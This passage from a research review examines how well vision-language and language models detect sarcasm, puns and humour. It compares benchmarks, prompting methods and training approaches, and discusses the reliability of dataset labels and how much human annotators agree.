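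The researchers suspected that models were recognising sarcasm from the caption alone. In one example, "I am so glad today! What a disgusting rainy day!", the two halves already contradict each other. The researchers had GPT-3.5 make such captions consistent, so that a reader would need the picture to detect the sarcasm. With a photo of rain, "I am so happy today! What a lovely sunny day!" would still be sarcastic, but a caption that complained about the rain throughout would not. In other captions, GPT-3.5 replaced words with synonyms, which should preserve the sarcasm, or with opposites, which should remove it.

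Models did noticeably worse on the reworded captions than on the originals. CogVLM2 could recognise some jokes from an inconsistent caption without the image, but failed when a few words changed.

The best model in the comparison, GPT-4o, was still well behind people on every kind of question about whether there was a punchline:

| Question | GPT-4o | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this pair contain a punchline? | 77.5% | 98.3% | 50% |
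| Which of two captions makes a punchline with this image? | 64.2% | 97.7% | 50% |
| Which of four options describes the pair? | 50.8% | 90.7% | 25% |

The second row is the most useful for interpreting PragMatch. GPT-4o had to choose between the joking caption and a plain description of the same image, so a general bias toward answering yes or no could not affect its answer. A two-way choice measures much the same thing as AUROC, the chance that the model scores the right caption above the wrong one. GPT-4o's score of 64.2% therefore suggests that its trouble with these jokes in 2024 went beyond a badly placed cut-off between yes and no.

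PunchBench is less informative about sarcasm because Ouyang and colleagues labelled the newly collected pairs by asking people whether each one made them laugh, and plenty of sarcasm isn't funny. A pair got a label only when more than 80% of voters agreed, which may be one reason people scored so much higher on PunchBench than on PragMatch. No PunchBench scores appear to have been published for models newer than GPT-4o and its contemporaries.

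### Newer models on puns

The closest comparable test of newer models uses puns. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Did There*, made 445 illustrated puns, such as two pears holding hands above the caption "We make a great pear". For each pun they made two similar versions that aren't puns. One replaced the punning word with a plain description of what was happening, and the other replaced it with an unrelated object in both the picture and the caption.

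On puns that depend on words sounding alike, GPT-5.1 recognised 93% of the real ones but rejected only 38% of the near misses. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 98% and rejected 27%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 97% and rejected 13%. Strong models, like small open ones, can therefore give one-sided answers. These three took a playful picture as a sign of a pun even when there was none, much as GPT-5.4 calls many sincere posts sarcastic.

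The researchers also asked each question in reverse to find out whether models were simply agreeing with it. LLaVA-1.6-13B recognised 97% of the sound-alike puns when asked whether the item was a pun, but only about 5% when asked whether it was not. GPT-5.1 was much more consistent, though it still took 42% of the near misses for puns when asked the reversed question.

Asking for an explanation helped here. When GPT-5.1 had to name the punning word, the word it stood for and both meanings, it rejected 91% of the near misses, though it also recognised fewer real puns (79%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only to 35%. In PragMatch, by contrast, extra reasoning made false alarms more common. This may be because a model explaining a pun has to find a second word that sounds like the first, and its explanation clearly fails if there isn't one. A model can always come up with an intended message for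 the author, with no similar check on whether it is right.

### What a test of intent would need

None of these tests isolates intent. PragMatch comes closest, but its mismatched captions are flat descriptions without praise. A model can reject "A wooden bench stands on a lawn" because it doesn't sound like a compliment, without judging whether the mismatch is deliberate. A high score on those captions is therefore weak evidence for Theory of Mind. A low score is more informative, and Qwen3-VL-32B's 14% with the long prompt suggests that a model can be good at finding a contradiction but bad at judging whether it is deliberate.

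Harder mismatched captions would be sincere posts that people wrote about other images. For example, "Perfect weather for a picnic", written about a sunny field, could appear with the photo of the flood. That would remove the difference in style, but readers would reasonably take the result for sarcasm, because the image and caption together would no longer show whether the contradiction was intended.

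A test of whether models can tell sarcasm from an accidental contradiction has to supply evidence about the author. It could keep the image and caption the same and change only how the caption was posted. In one version, the author posts it from the picnic ground as the water rises. In the other, a scheduling program publishes a caption the author wrote a week earlier. A model that only finds contradictions would give both versions the same answer, while one that reasons about intent should give different answers. In a similar experiment with people, Rao and colleagues found that the same mismatched reply seemed less ironic to readers who believed an AI had written it.

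Such a test should also ask models to choose which of the two versions is sarcastic, as PunchBench does with captions, so that a tendency to say yes or no cannot determine the score. It would need human answers to every item, because the PragMatch annotators disagreed on more than a fifth of the sarcasm judgements. The extra fact would have to be relevant without revealing the answer, since a sentence stating that the author is joking would turn the test into reading comprehension.

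## Whether guided reasoning and training close the gap

Each explanation suggests a remedy that can test it. If models fail because they never work out what the author meant, prompting them to do so should remove many of the errors. If they fail because they lack practice, training should help.

A higher score doesn't always mean that a model recognizes sarcasm better, though. A new prompt may only change how readily the model answers "sarcastic". For example, adding objects and facts to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy but not its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes sarcastic from non-sarcastic examples. Training may raise scores by teaching a model the patterns of one dataset, such as what its annotators tended to call sarcastic.

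### Prompts that spell out the steps

In *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suspected that people detect sarcasm by weighing many cues at once rather than step by step. They wrote prompts of both kinds to see which worked better. The tests used only text, from two collections of online debate comments (IAC-V1 and IAC-V2), the SemEval tweets and the MUStARD transcripts.

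Their stepwise prompt, chain of contradiction, asks the model for the surface sentiment of a remark, then for its true intention, and then whether the two match. Bagging of cues, which has no fixed order, draws random subsets from ten kinds of cue, such as punctuation, common knowledge and emotional words. The model judges whether the remark is sarcastic from each subset, and the majority vote decides. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the four collections.

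| Model | Plain question | Ordinary chain-of-thought prompt | Chain of contradiction | Bagging of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 55.7 | 70.7 | 66.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 44.9 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.9 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 43.2 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 43.9 |

An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt lowered GPT-4o's score by 12 points. Chain of contradiction, which asks the model to compare what the words say with what the speaker means, raised GPT-4o's score by three points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about one and a half, but did not help the small models. If that comparison were the missing step, the prompt should have helped more.

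A fourth method, tensor of cues, gave the small models their best scores, 65.2 for Llama and 68.4 for Qwen. Yao and colleagues take this as a hint that sarcasm detection is not sequential, but conclude that their results do not settle the question. This is weak evidence, because the method trains extra weights on labelled posts and the other prompts in the table do not. The three methods without training also made more false alarms than misses, so prompting a model to look for signs of sarcasm may make it more likely to label a post sarcastic.

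*Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2024) puts more of the theory of irony into the prompt. The model summarises the conversation, repeats the remark, and then answers six questions about what the remark implies, what it takes for granted, what the speaker hopes to achieve, whether the tone is positive or negative, whether the speaker is pretending, and how the literal and implied meanings differ. In a second call, the model reviews its own analysis, says what should change, and gives a verdict. The table shows accuracy with a plain question and with this method.

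| Model | SemEval tweets | MUStARD transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.0% → 86.7% | 67.2% → 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1% → 81.5% | 74.8% → 72.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.4% → 78.2% | 54.6% → 53.5% |

GPT-4o's gain of 23 points on the tweets is the largest that any prompt in these studies produced for a large model. But on MUStARD, the method helped neither Claude nor Llama. If inferring intent were the missing step, it is unclear why supplying it helped one model and not another on the same dialogues.

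The comparison is also flawed because Lee and colleagues copied the plain-prompt scores from Yao and colleagues instead of running those prompts themselves. Differences in model version, test items or how each team read the answers could account for part of the gain. Some of the new scores also look wrong. Llama-3-8B has an accuracy of 53.5 and a macro-F1 of 54.7 on MUStARD, but macro-F1 cannot exceed accuracy when every item gets one of two answers.

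Later work gives the method some independent support. Iskandardinata and colleagues used the same prompting method with Llama-3-8B and got a macro-F1 of 76.1 on SemEval, close to the 77.7 that Lee and colleagues reported. Neither this result nor the gains in *Nek Minit* show which of the six questions matters. Lee and colleagues never removed the questions one at a time, so the gain could come from those about intent, the one about tone, or having the model take a second look.

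### Separate estimates of meaning, expectation and intent

WM-SAR, the system described in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, makes it easier to see which step matters, because each step produces a number. Several copies of GPT-4.1-mini receive the same text with different instructions:

- One rates the literal meaning, M, from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and ignores context.
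- One guesses the situation, including who is speaking to whom and what has just happened.
- One rates how people would normally judge that situation, E, on the same scale.
- One rates how well the remark fits a typical sarcastic intention, T, from 0 to 1.

The method then uses ordinary arithmetic to calculate the discrepancy, D = M − E, and check whether M and E have opposite signs. A logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input, estimates the probability of sarcasm from the size of D, the sign comparison, T and various combinations of them.

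Suppose a post reads "The field is under water. Perfect weather for a picnic." To use invented numbers, the second sentence might get M = 0.9 and the flood E = −0.7, so D = 1.6 and the signs differ. If the post contains only the second sentence, the system has to infer the situation from the cheerful remark and will probably infer sunny weather. E might then be 0.8 and D only 0.1.

In one published error, the system missed the sarcasm in "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." It rated both the literal meaning and the expected judgement at 0.8, so it found no discrepancy and rated the sarcastic intention at only 0.1. The system guesses the situation from the remark itself, so it has nothing else to compare the remark with. A photo could supply independent evidence, but the researchers tested only text.

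The paper tests the signals by removing them one at a time. Removing T lowered performance substantially on all three collections. Removing the size of D lowered it less, and removing the sign comparison hardly changed it on SemEval. The features built from T also had the largest positive weights in the classifier. The paper concludes that reasoning about intention is the core of the system and that discrepancy is an aid.

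That seems to favour the view that intent is the hard part, but T does not isolate intent, because rating how well a remark fits a typical sarcastic intention is very close to judging whether it is sarcastic. The ablation may therefore show only that the model's direct judgement is more useful than a discrepancy computed from guesses. The individual weights are also unreliable, because many of the inputs are computed from the same two numbers with different formulas.

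The full method raised average accuracy from 73.1% for a plain question to 75.0%, or about 26 more correct answers out of roughly 1,300. The researchers asked the plain question of the same model, which makes the comparison fairer than Lee and colleagues'. But they used labelled posts to fit the classifier and choose its cut-off, and did neither for the plain question. Tuning a cut-off might have been enough to produce a two-point gain.

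The same tests weaken the case for chain of contradiction, which lowered GPT-4.1-mini's average macro-F1 from 73.0 to 71.2. In the original study, it had raised GPT-4o's by three points.

*RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model examples as well as steps to follow. For each new text, it finds the three most similar sarcastic posts and the three most similar sincere ones in a labelled collection. GPT-4o explains why each post has its label, then chooses one of three plans, depending on whether the remark violates an expectation, needs outside knowledge or is simply ironic. Other copies of GPT-4o carry out the plan, and a final copy decides whether the text is sarcastic.

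Macro-F1 averaged 77.7 on the four collections that Yao and colleagues used, compared with 67.8 for a plain question. The plain-question scores match those of Yao and colleagues to the second decimal, so Zhou and colleagues probably copied them. Zhou and colleagues' own macro-F1 on SemEval, 87.1, is again higher than their accuracy, 86.3, which is impossible for a task with two answers.

The ablations do not single out a missing step:

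| Part removed | Loss in average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Choice of plan | 3.3 |
| Search for inconsistencies | 3.1 |
| Retrieved examples | 2.7 |
| Detection of rhetorical devices | 2.6 |
| Background knowledge | 2.4 |

Looking for inconsistencies and supplying knowledge help almost equally, and each corresponds to one of the rival explanations for why sarcasm is hard. Without the retrieved examples, the system still scored about seven points higher than with the plain question alone.

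Retrieval helped most on SemEval, where accuracy rose from 80.9% to 86.3%, and not at all on MUStARD. It can also mislead the system. For one sincere tweet about people who refer to themselves in the plural, the system retrieved mocking tweets with a similar format, which led the planning step to predict "indirect mockery". The later steps found only mild irony, but the system still labeled the tweet sarcastic, with 85% confidence. On SemEval, 97% of the system's errors were false alarms. The researchers blame hashtags and username mentions, which resemble those in sarcastic tweets.

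### Training on clips, with and without a check on the evidence

Training improves small models that process sound or images more than prompting does. The November 2026 version of *SarcasmReasoner* trains Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on English sitcom clips from MUStARD++ and Chinese stand-up clips from MCSD.

A larger model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, first analyses each training clip eight times. Every analysis lists evidence from the words, the voice and the picture, combines it and gives a verdict. The researchers keep the analyses that reach the right verdict and train the small model to imitate them.

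They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers per clip and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for an answer is

R = (correct verdict) + 0.1 × (proper format) + 0.1 × α × (grounding),

where α rises from 0 to 1 during training. Grounding measures whether the cited evidence is really in the clip. A separate small model scores it, having learned from pairs of other models that judged whether descriptions matched the words, the sound or the video. An answer gets the grounding reward only if its verdict is correct.

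| System | English clips, macro-F1 | Chinese clips, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, zero-shot | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, zero-shot | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Small model after imitation | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| With reinforcement learning, no grounding reward | 70.2 | 75.9 |
| With the grounding reward | 72.1 | 77.1 |
| Support vector machine | 70.1 | 73.7 |

The small model outperformed its teacher after training. It also became better at telling sarcastic clips from sincere ones, rather than just more or less ready to call a clip sarcastic. Given that about half the clips were sarcastic, the published F1 scores for the two classes imply that the untrained model wrongly flagged about 68% of the sincere Chinese clips and the fully trained one about 22%, while both found about three quarters of the sarcastic ones. The model's d′, a measure of how well it separates the two classes, rose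 from 0.3 to about 1.5 on the Chinese clips and from 0.3 to about 1.2 on the English ones.

However, much of the gain does not need reasoning. The support vector machine in the last row, a conventional classifier that gives only a label, was trained on the same clips and came within two points of the full system in English and within three and a half in Chinese. Imitation accounts for most of the small model's improvement in both languages, and none of the later differences in English is statistically significant. In Chinese, reinforcement learning improved significantly on imitation, but the grounding reward did not add a further significant improvement. The researchers trained each version only once.

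Training a model on one collection and testing it on the other gives a rough idea of how much it learned about sarcasm in general. After imitation training on Chinese clips, the model scored 63.7 on the English clips, nine points above the untrained model, compared with a gain of 14 points from training on English clips. Training on English clips raised the score on Chinese clips by 7.5 points, compared with 17.6 from training on Chinese clips. The gains that didn't transfer could come from patterns specific to one collection, but the collections differ in both language and genre, so some may come from skills that an English sitcom requires and Chinese stand-up does not.

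To find out whether the reasoning cites real cues, three annotators compared explanations from different versions of the model for 50 clips per language. They did not know which version wrote which explanation, or whether the clip was sarcastic. For visual evidence in English, they preferred the version with the grounding reward in 55% of judgements and the version without it in 14%, and called the rest ties. In Chinese, the figures were 41% and 17%. The differences were smaller for evidence from words and voice, and many judgements were ties.

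The grounding reward made descriptions of faces and gestures more believable, but the comparison does not show what share of the cues were invented or whether the cues decided the model's answer. To test the second point, the researchers propose removing or replacing the sound or the video to see whether the answer changes. The version with the grounding reward also made more false alarms than the one without it, in both languages.

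### Locating what the sarcasm is about

A model that detects sarcasm for the right reason should be able to point to what triggers it. *GRASP* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to judge whether a captioned image is sarcastic, quote the words that carry the sarcasm and draw a box around the relevant part of the image. In one post, the words are "soooo expected. not" and the box surrounds a plane flying dangerously low.

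The model learns to describe the objects in the image with their coordinates, analyse the text and check whether image and text agree. Qwen3.5-Plus was given the correct answers and wrote the training examples, which three master's students checked. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct labels, boxes and quoted words. The boxes and the quoted words each have a weight of 0.4 in the reward, and the label has a weight of only 0.15.

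The table shows detection results on two collections. The last three columns come from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The GPT-5.4 row comes from Guo and colleagues' scores.

| Collection | Model | Accuracy | Sarcastic posts found | Other posts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTI-MAX | Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 71.5% | 94% | 61% | 1.3 |
| MSTI-MAX | Qwen3-VL-8B after GRASP training | 84.1% | 87% | 21% | 2.0 |
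| MSTI-MAX | Gemini 3 Pro, zero-shot | 86.4% | 86% | 13% | 2.2 |
| MMSD2.0 | Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 62.7% | 89% | 58% | 1.1 |
| MMSD2.0 | Qwen3-VL-8B after GRASP training | 78.3% | 79% | 22% | 1.6 |
| MMSD2.0 | GPT-5.4, zero-shot | 72.9% | 97% | 45% | 2.0 |

Training made Qwen3-VL-8B better at telling sarcastic posts from non-sarcastic ones and less likely to label a post sarcastic. On MMSD2.0, the trained model is five points more accurate than GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 has the higher d′, meaning it separates the two kinds of post better. GPT-5.4's threshold for labelling a post sarcastic seems far too low for this dataset.

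Gemini 3 Pro detected sarcasm on MSTI-MAX better than any of the trained models, without training on the collection. This appears to be the only published score for a Gemini 3 model on captioned images. Since nobody has tested Gemini 3 Pro on MMSD2.0 or MMSD3.0, it is unclear whether it is better than GPT-5.4 or MSTI-MAX is easier.

The makeup of MSTI-MAX could inflate the scores of every system trained on it. The original collection was almost entirely sarcastic, so the researchers added sincere posts from the training sets of MMSD and MMSD2.0. These additions make up 500 of the 513 sincere posts in the test set, so a model could learn differences between the sources instead of sarcasm. BERT-large, which was given only the text, reached 81.6% after training. The test on MMSD2.0 is not fully independent either, because the training data included sincere posts from the same source.

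The trained model locates targets much better than the large ones do. It scored 51.3 on a measure that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the annotators' box by at least half, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.1. Its F1 for the quoted words was 41.1, and Gemini's was 11.9. Gemini may interpret the joke correctly and still choose different words or a larger box than the annotators did, since it was never shown their conventions. The text-only BERT-large scored 42.5 on the words, so that part of the task apparently depends more on learning those conventions than on relating text to image.

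### Evidence from cartoon captions

Humour is a cleaner test of whether models can learn to interpret a clash. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, 2026) trained models on the *New Yorker* caption contest. One cartoon shows a giant amoeba in an airline seat, and the winning choice among five captions is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." All five captions are jokes, so a model cannot find the right one by separating jokes from plain descriptions, which was possible in PragMatch.

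The training has three stages. The model first trains on texts about cartoons and caption writing, then learns to imitate step-by-step analyses that identify the odd element in the picture and the caption that makes sense of it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct choices, with extra rewards for good style and for reasoning that mentions what is in the picture.

Vural and colleagues report that the trained 72-billion-parameter model chose the caption the public preferred in 76.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat non-experts and every other model in the comparison, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The training also helped on two other humour collections that the models had not seen.

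This suggests that practice at resolving a clash, as well as noticing it, can help a model interpret pictures. The evidence about sarcasm is indirect, because every caption in the contest is an intentional joke, so the model never has to decide whether the writer meant the clash. Which joke people prefer also depends on taste.

### Which studies ruled out a change in readiness or dataset habits

Three controls help separate a real improvement in sarcasm detection from simpler explanations. Running a plain prompt on the same model rules out differences between teams and model versions. Using a measure that doesn't depend on the decision threshold, such as AUROC or a forced choice between two items, rules out a change in how readily the model labels items sarcastic. Testing on another dataset shows whether the improvement depends on patterns specific to the original one.

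| Study | Plain prompt on the same model | Measure that ignores the cut-off | Other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | yes | no | not needed for the untrained prompts |
| Lee and colleagues | no, copied | no | not needed |
| WM-SAR | yes | no | no |
| Zhou and colleagues | apparently copied | no | no |
| *SarcasmReasoner* | yes | no, but d′ can be estimated | yes, in the other language |
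| *GRASP* | yes | no, but d′ can be estimated | yes, with a shared source |
| Vural and colleagues | yes | yes, choice between two | yes, two |

The studies of prompts and agents make the strongest claims about intent but have the weakest controls. Their controls should include a dummy prompt with the same length and number of steps, but without questions about intent or contradiction. The SEAF tests used a control of this kind, a summary of similar length.

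None of the seven studies tested its system on accidental mismatches. This matters most for GRASP, whose training includes a step that checks whether image and text agree. PragMatch's chain-of-thought prompt, which included a similar step, made false alarms on mismatched captions much more common.

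## How much of the measured difficulty comes from labels and benchmarks

All of these scores, before and after training, measure how often a model agrees with a dataset's labels. A model can lose points without misunderstanding anything if the label is wrong or if reasonable people read the post differently. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* that the same post can plausibly be both sarcastic and sincere, which makes a yes-or-no label look more certain than it is. Datasets can also inflate scores, because surface clues may let a model find the right label without understanding the post.

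### Hashtags, authors and outsiders

Someone building a dataset can decide whether the picnic post is sarcastic by looking for a hashtag such as #sarcasm, asking the person who wrote it, or asking other people how they read it. These methods often produce different labels.

MMSD relies on hashtags as labels, which are easy to collect. Some sarcastic tweets lack a hashtag, and *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) points out other problems. A tweet that complains about sarcasm may have the hashtag without being sarcastic. People may also add the hashtag mainly when readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm, so a collection built this way may contain mostly one kind of sarcasm.

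To get labels from authors, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it sincerely. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey, and a linguist removed tweets with unclear explanations. This left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets, none with the usual hashtags.

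In one of the sarcastic tweets, someone thanks another user "for being so entertaining" at a book signing. The explanation is that the author at the signing had accused this person of lying about their travel plans. A stranger could easily take the thanks as sincere.

Oprea and Magdy had three outsiders judge each tweet in a test set of 459 and took the majority verdict. The outsiders recognised 61 of the 87 tweets that their authors meant as sarcastic, or 70%. They also labelled 50 other tweets sarcastic, so 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were not meant that way. Any two outsiders agreed only weakly, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39.

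Sarcasm hashtags also often don't match readers' judgments. Riloff and colleagues had people label tweets with the hashtags hidden. The labellers judged 58% of the tweets with a sarcasm hashtag to be non-sarcastic, and found sarcasm in only 26 of the 1,001 tweets without one.

The author's report is the best evidence of intent, though a few authors may have misremembered or exaggerated a tweet's sarcasm to fit the survey. The report is not always the fairest label for a test, because when nothing in a post reveals the sarcasm, a model that misses it has done no worse than a careful reader. Oprea and Magdy suggest choosing the label by purpose, using the author's intent to work out someone's opinion and the audience's reading to detect hate speech.

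In 2025, Hyewon Jang and Diego Frassinelli linked sarcasm that speakers intended but observers missed to how annoyed the speaker felt, and found that models also did worse on these remarks. This suggests that some of the models' apparent weakness comes from remarks that convey sarcasm poorly. In a 2024 paper, *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, they had trained detectors on four datasets that differed in who supplied the labels, where the text came from and its style.

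### What changed in MMSD2.0

Qin and colleagues questioned the original MMSD because RoBERTa, which reads only text, reached 94.0% accuracy on it, almost seven points more than the best earlier detector that also used the images. Sarcastic posts averaged more than one hashtag, while other posts averaged fewer than one. About 81% of the emoji appeared in only one of the two classes. A detector could therefore do well by counting hashtags and memorising which emoji appeared in each class.

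MMSD2.0 leaves both out and corrects errors in the non-sarcastic labels. Judging from the published counts, about 1,100 of the 14,075 rechecked posts, or 8%, were relabeled as sarcastic. Qin and colleagues write that the correction changed over half of the dataset, but that is the share they rechecked, not the share they changed.

They then compared detectors on both versions:

| Detector | Input | Accuracy on MMSD | Accuracy on MMSD2.0 |
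|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | text | 94.0% | 79.7% |
| HKE | text and image | 87.4% | 76.5% |
| CMGCN | text and image | 86.5% | 79.8% |
| Cai and colleagues' detector | text and image | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Multi-view CLIP, Qin and colleagues' own | text and image | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| ViT | image | 67.8% | 72.0% |

Relabeling changed 78 of the 2,409 test labels, about 3%, while RoBERTa lost 14 points, so the new labels cannot explain most of the fall. The missing hashtags and emoji probably matter more. But some deleted hashtags were legitimate evidence of the writer's attitude as well as giveaways. One post in the paper originally included "#terrible_food", which shows a human reader what the writer thought of the meal. Removing such hashtags makes the task harder, which partly explains the lower scores.

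ViT, which saw only the images, improved. The images had not changed, so the corrected labels may simply fit them better.

The correction also skipped the posts already labelled sarcastic, although their hashtags were now gone. In the test set, 959 of the 1,037 sarcastic posts still have the label that came from a hashtag, while outsiders decided all the other labels. A sarcastic label therefore mostly means that the author announced sarcasm, while a non-sarcastic label means that a reader saw none. Riloff's tweets suggest that readers would not recognise many of the announced posts as sarcastic, and people missed the sarcasm in more than a quarter of those that Mukhametsharip and colleagues drew from the same dataset.

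Surface cues also remain in MMSD2.0. Mukhametsharip and colleagues checked sarcastic posts from its test set for the cues they use in their editing tests, and found stylistic cues in 62.8% and text in the image in 76.5%. These figures do not show how much the cues help a detector, because sincere posts may have them just as often.

Even scores on the same version of MMSD can be hard to compare. Verma and colleagues' detector, HCIG, relies on RoBERTa when its image branch is removed, and in that form it scored 84.2% on the original MMSD. Qin and colleagues scored ten points higher with RoBERTa alone. The two teams may have prepared the tweets differently.

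### Twelve models, four tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether models' answers are as unstable as they believe the labels to be. They gave 12 open vision-language models all 2,409 posts in the MMSD2.0 test set, with four tasks:

- decide whether the post is sarcastic or non-sarcastic
- decide whether it is sarcastic, non-sarcastic or neutral, where neutral means that either reading is possible
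- look for a sarcastic reading and score it from 0 to 1
- look for a literal reading and score it from 0 to 1

Each task had three prompts that differed only in wording, and the researchers used the majority answer. In the two scoring tasks, a sarcasm score above 0.5 or a literal score below 0.5 counted as "sarcastic".

The table's three middle columns give the share of posts each model labelled sarcastic, calculated from the published results. The last column gives the share without a definite verdict when "neutral" was allowed, either because the model chose "neutral" or because the three prompts produced no majority.

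| Model | Accuracy, two labels | Sarcastic, two labels | Sarcastic, sarcasm score | Sarcastic, literal score | No verdict, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 78.5% | 38% | 63% | 12% | 26% |
| InternVL2-76B | 76.9% | 46% | 52% | 22% | 22% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.5% | 46% | 99% | 1% | 61% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 66.7% | 20% | 85% | 16% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 60.2% | 11% | 4% | 95% | 1% |
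| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.8% | 16% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 52.8% | 51% | 61% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 46.4% | 88% | 94% | 2% | 33% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 44.5% | 62% | 98% | 3% | 2% |
| InternVL2-2B | 43.3% | 99% | 76% | 20% | 7% |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.1% | 100% | 72% | 27% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.1% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 3% |

Always answering "not sarcastic" would be right 57.0% of the time, so half of the models did worse than a constant answer. (For SmolVLM, the scoring columns cover only the 61% to 64% of posts that received a definite label.)

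Qwen2-VL-72B scored 78.5%, while GPT-5.4, a much newer model, scored 72.9% on the same posts in a different team's test. Qwen found about 69% of the sarcastic posts and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. GPT-5.4 still separates sarcastic posts from the others better, with a d′ of 2.0 against Qwen's 1.6.

Chen and colleagues measured consistency across the three wordings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and uses the same scale. Models were more consistent when choosing a label than when scoring a reading, and those with over 70 billion parameters were more consistent than most smaller ones. Alpha could not be calculated for InternVL2-8B because it answered "sarcastic" to every post under every wording. When a model gave the same label under two wordings, its explanations had a BERTScore similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

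Changing the task affected the results much more than changing the wording. Qwen2-VL-72B labelled 38% of posts sarcastic when it had to choose between sarcastic and non-sarcastic, 63% when asked to look for sarcasm, and 12% when asked to look for a literal meaning. It labelled one post about a car repair and Valentine's Day "non-sarcastic" with high confidence, then "neutral" when that option was available. When asked for a sarcastic reading of the same post, it described an ironic contrast between romance and car maintenance.

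LLaVA-1.5-13B gave nearly every post a high score whichever reading it was looking for, and Llama gave nearly every post a low one. For these models, a tendency to score high or low regardless of the post is a simpler and better explanation of the results that Chen and colleagues take as evidence that sarcasm is a matter of degree. Even a good model may find a sarcastic reading because the prompt asked for one, as seems to happen when a chain-of-thought prompt asks for the author's message.

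The models also seem to have treated "neutral" partly as another word for "not sarcastic", which makes their use of it weaker evidence of ambiguity than it looks. When Qwen2-VL-72B could answer "neutral", it called almost exactly as many posts sarcastic as before, 39%, and nearly all of the neutral posts came out of the non-sarcastic share. If it had used the option for ambiguous posts, some would have come from the posts it had called sarcastic. By the dataset's labels, about 23% of the neutral posts were sarcastic, close to the 21% among posts it had called non-sarcastic when it had only two choices. Qwen2-VL-7B almost stopped using "non-sarcastic" once it had the third option.

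The twelve models split evenly on 18% of the posts in the two-label task. However, four of them answered "sarcastic" to at least 88% of posts and several others rarely did, so ties were likely even on clear posts.

### How much people agree

Human disagreement is better evidence of ambiguity, but it varies widely between studies. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, found some of the lowest agreement. They asked 33 people, mostly academics from across Europe, to rate 25 sentences for sarcasm on a five-point scale. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.25, compared with 0.95 when they rated 25 other sentences for sentiment. Eight set-ups of seven language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also had alphas of 0.25 and 0.95.

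Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Alpha is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

and chance disagreement is small when most ratings are similar. The sarcasm ratings had a standard deviation of 1.07, against 1.60 for sentiment. If people had disagreed as much as they did but spread their ratings as widely as for sentiment, alpha would have been about 0.66, assuming that the measure squares the differences between ratings. That is much better than 0.25 and still far below 0.95.

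The sentences also had no context. "You've really outdone yourself this time" was meant as an example of strong sarcasm, but it could just as well be a compliment. GPT-4 rated the same sentences on three evenings in August 2024, and the consistency of its ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.299 for sarcasm and 0.990 for sentiment.

Two studies add languages or material that the image collections lack. *Mawqif-XT* (2026) labelled Arabic tweets about subjects such as women driving. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025) had two language models label 11,024 podcast utterances. The models disagreed on 2,884 of these, and two doctoral students in phonetics judged those by listening. The agreement scores for sarcasm below are kappas except where noted.

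| Material | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with several images, Zhao and colleagues | two graduate students per post, who could search for context | 0.816 |
| MMSD2.0, Qin and colleagues | a new annotator rechecking 1,000 posts | 0.811 |
| Chinese posts with images, *CFMS* | people who had studied the task | 0.69 |
| Ambiguous podcast utterances | two phonetics students | 0.58 |
| Arabic tweets, *Mawqif-XT* | several annotators | 0.526 (measure not specified) |
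| Captions in PragMatch, Mukhametsharip and colleagues | two people | 0.518 |
| Reddit comments, Srirag and colleagues | two people per variety of English | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| Tweets labelled by their authors, Oprea and Magdy | three outsiders | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Isolated sentences, Bojić and colleagues | 33 people | 0.25 (alpha) |

The highest scores come from trained annotators or from people who could look up what a post referred to, and the lowest from people who judged short texts without context. Pictures may help too, but the studies differ in too many ways to separate these effects.

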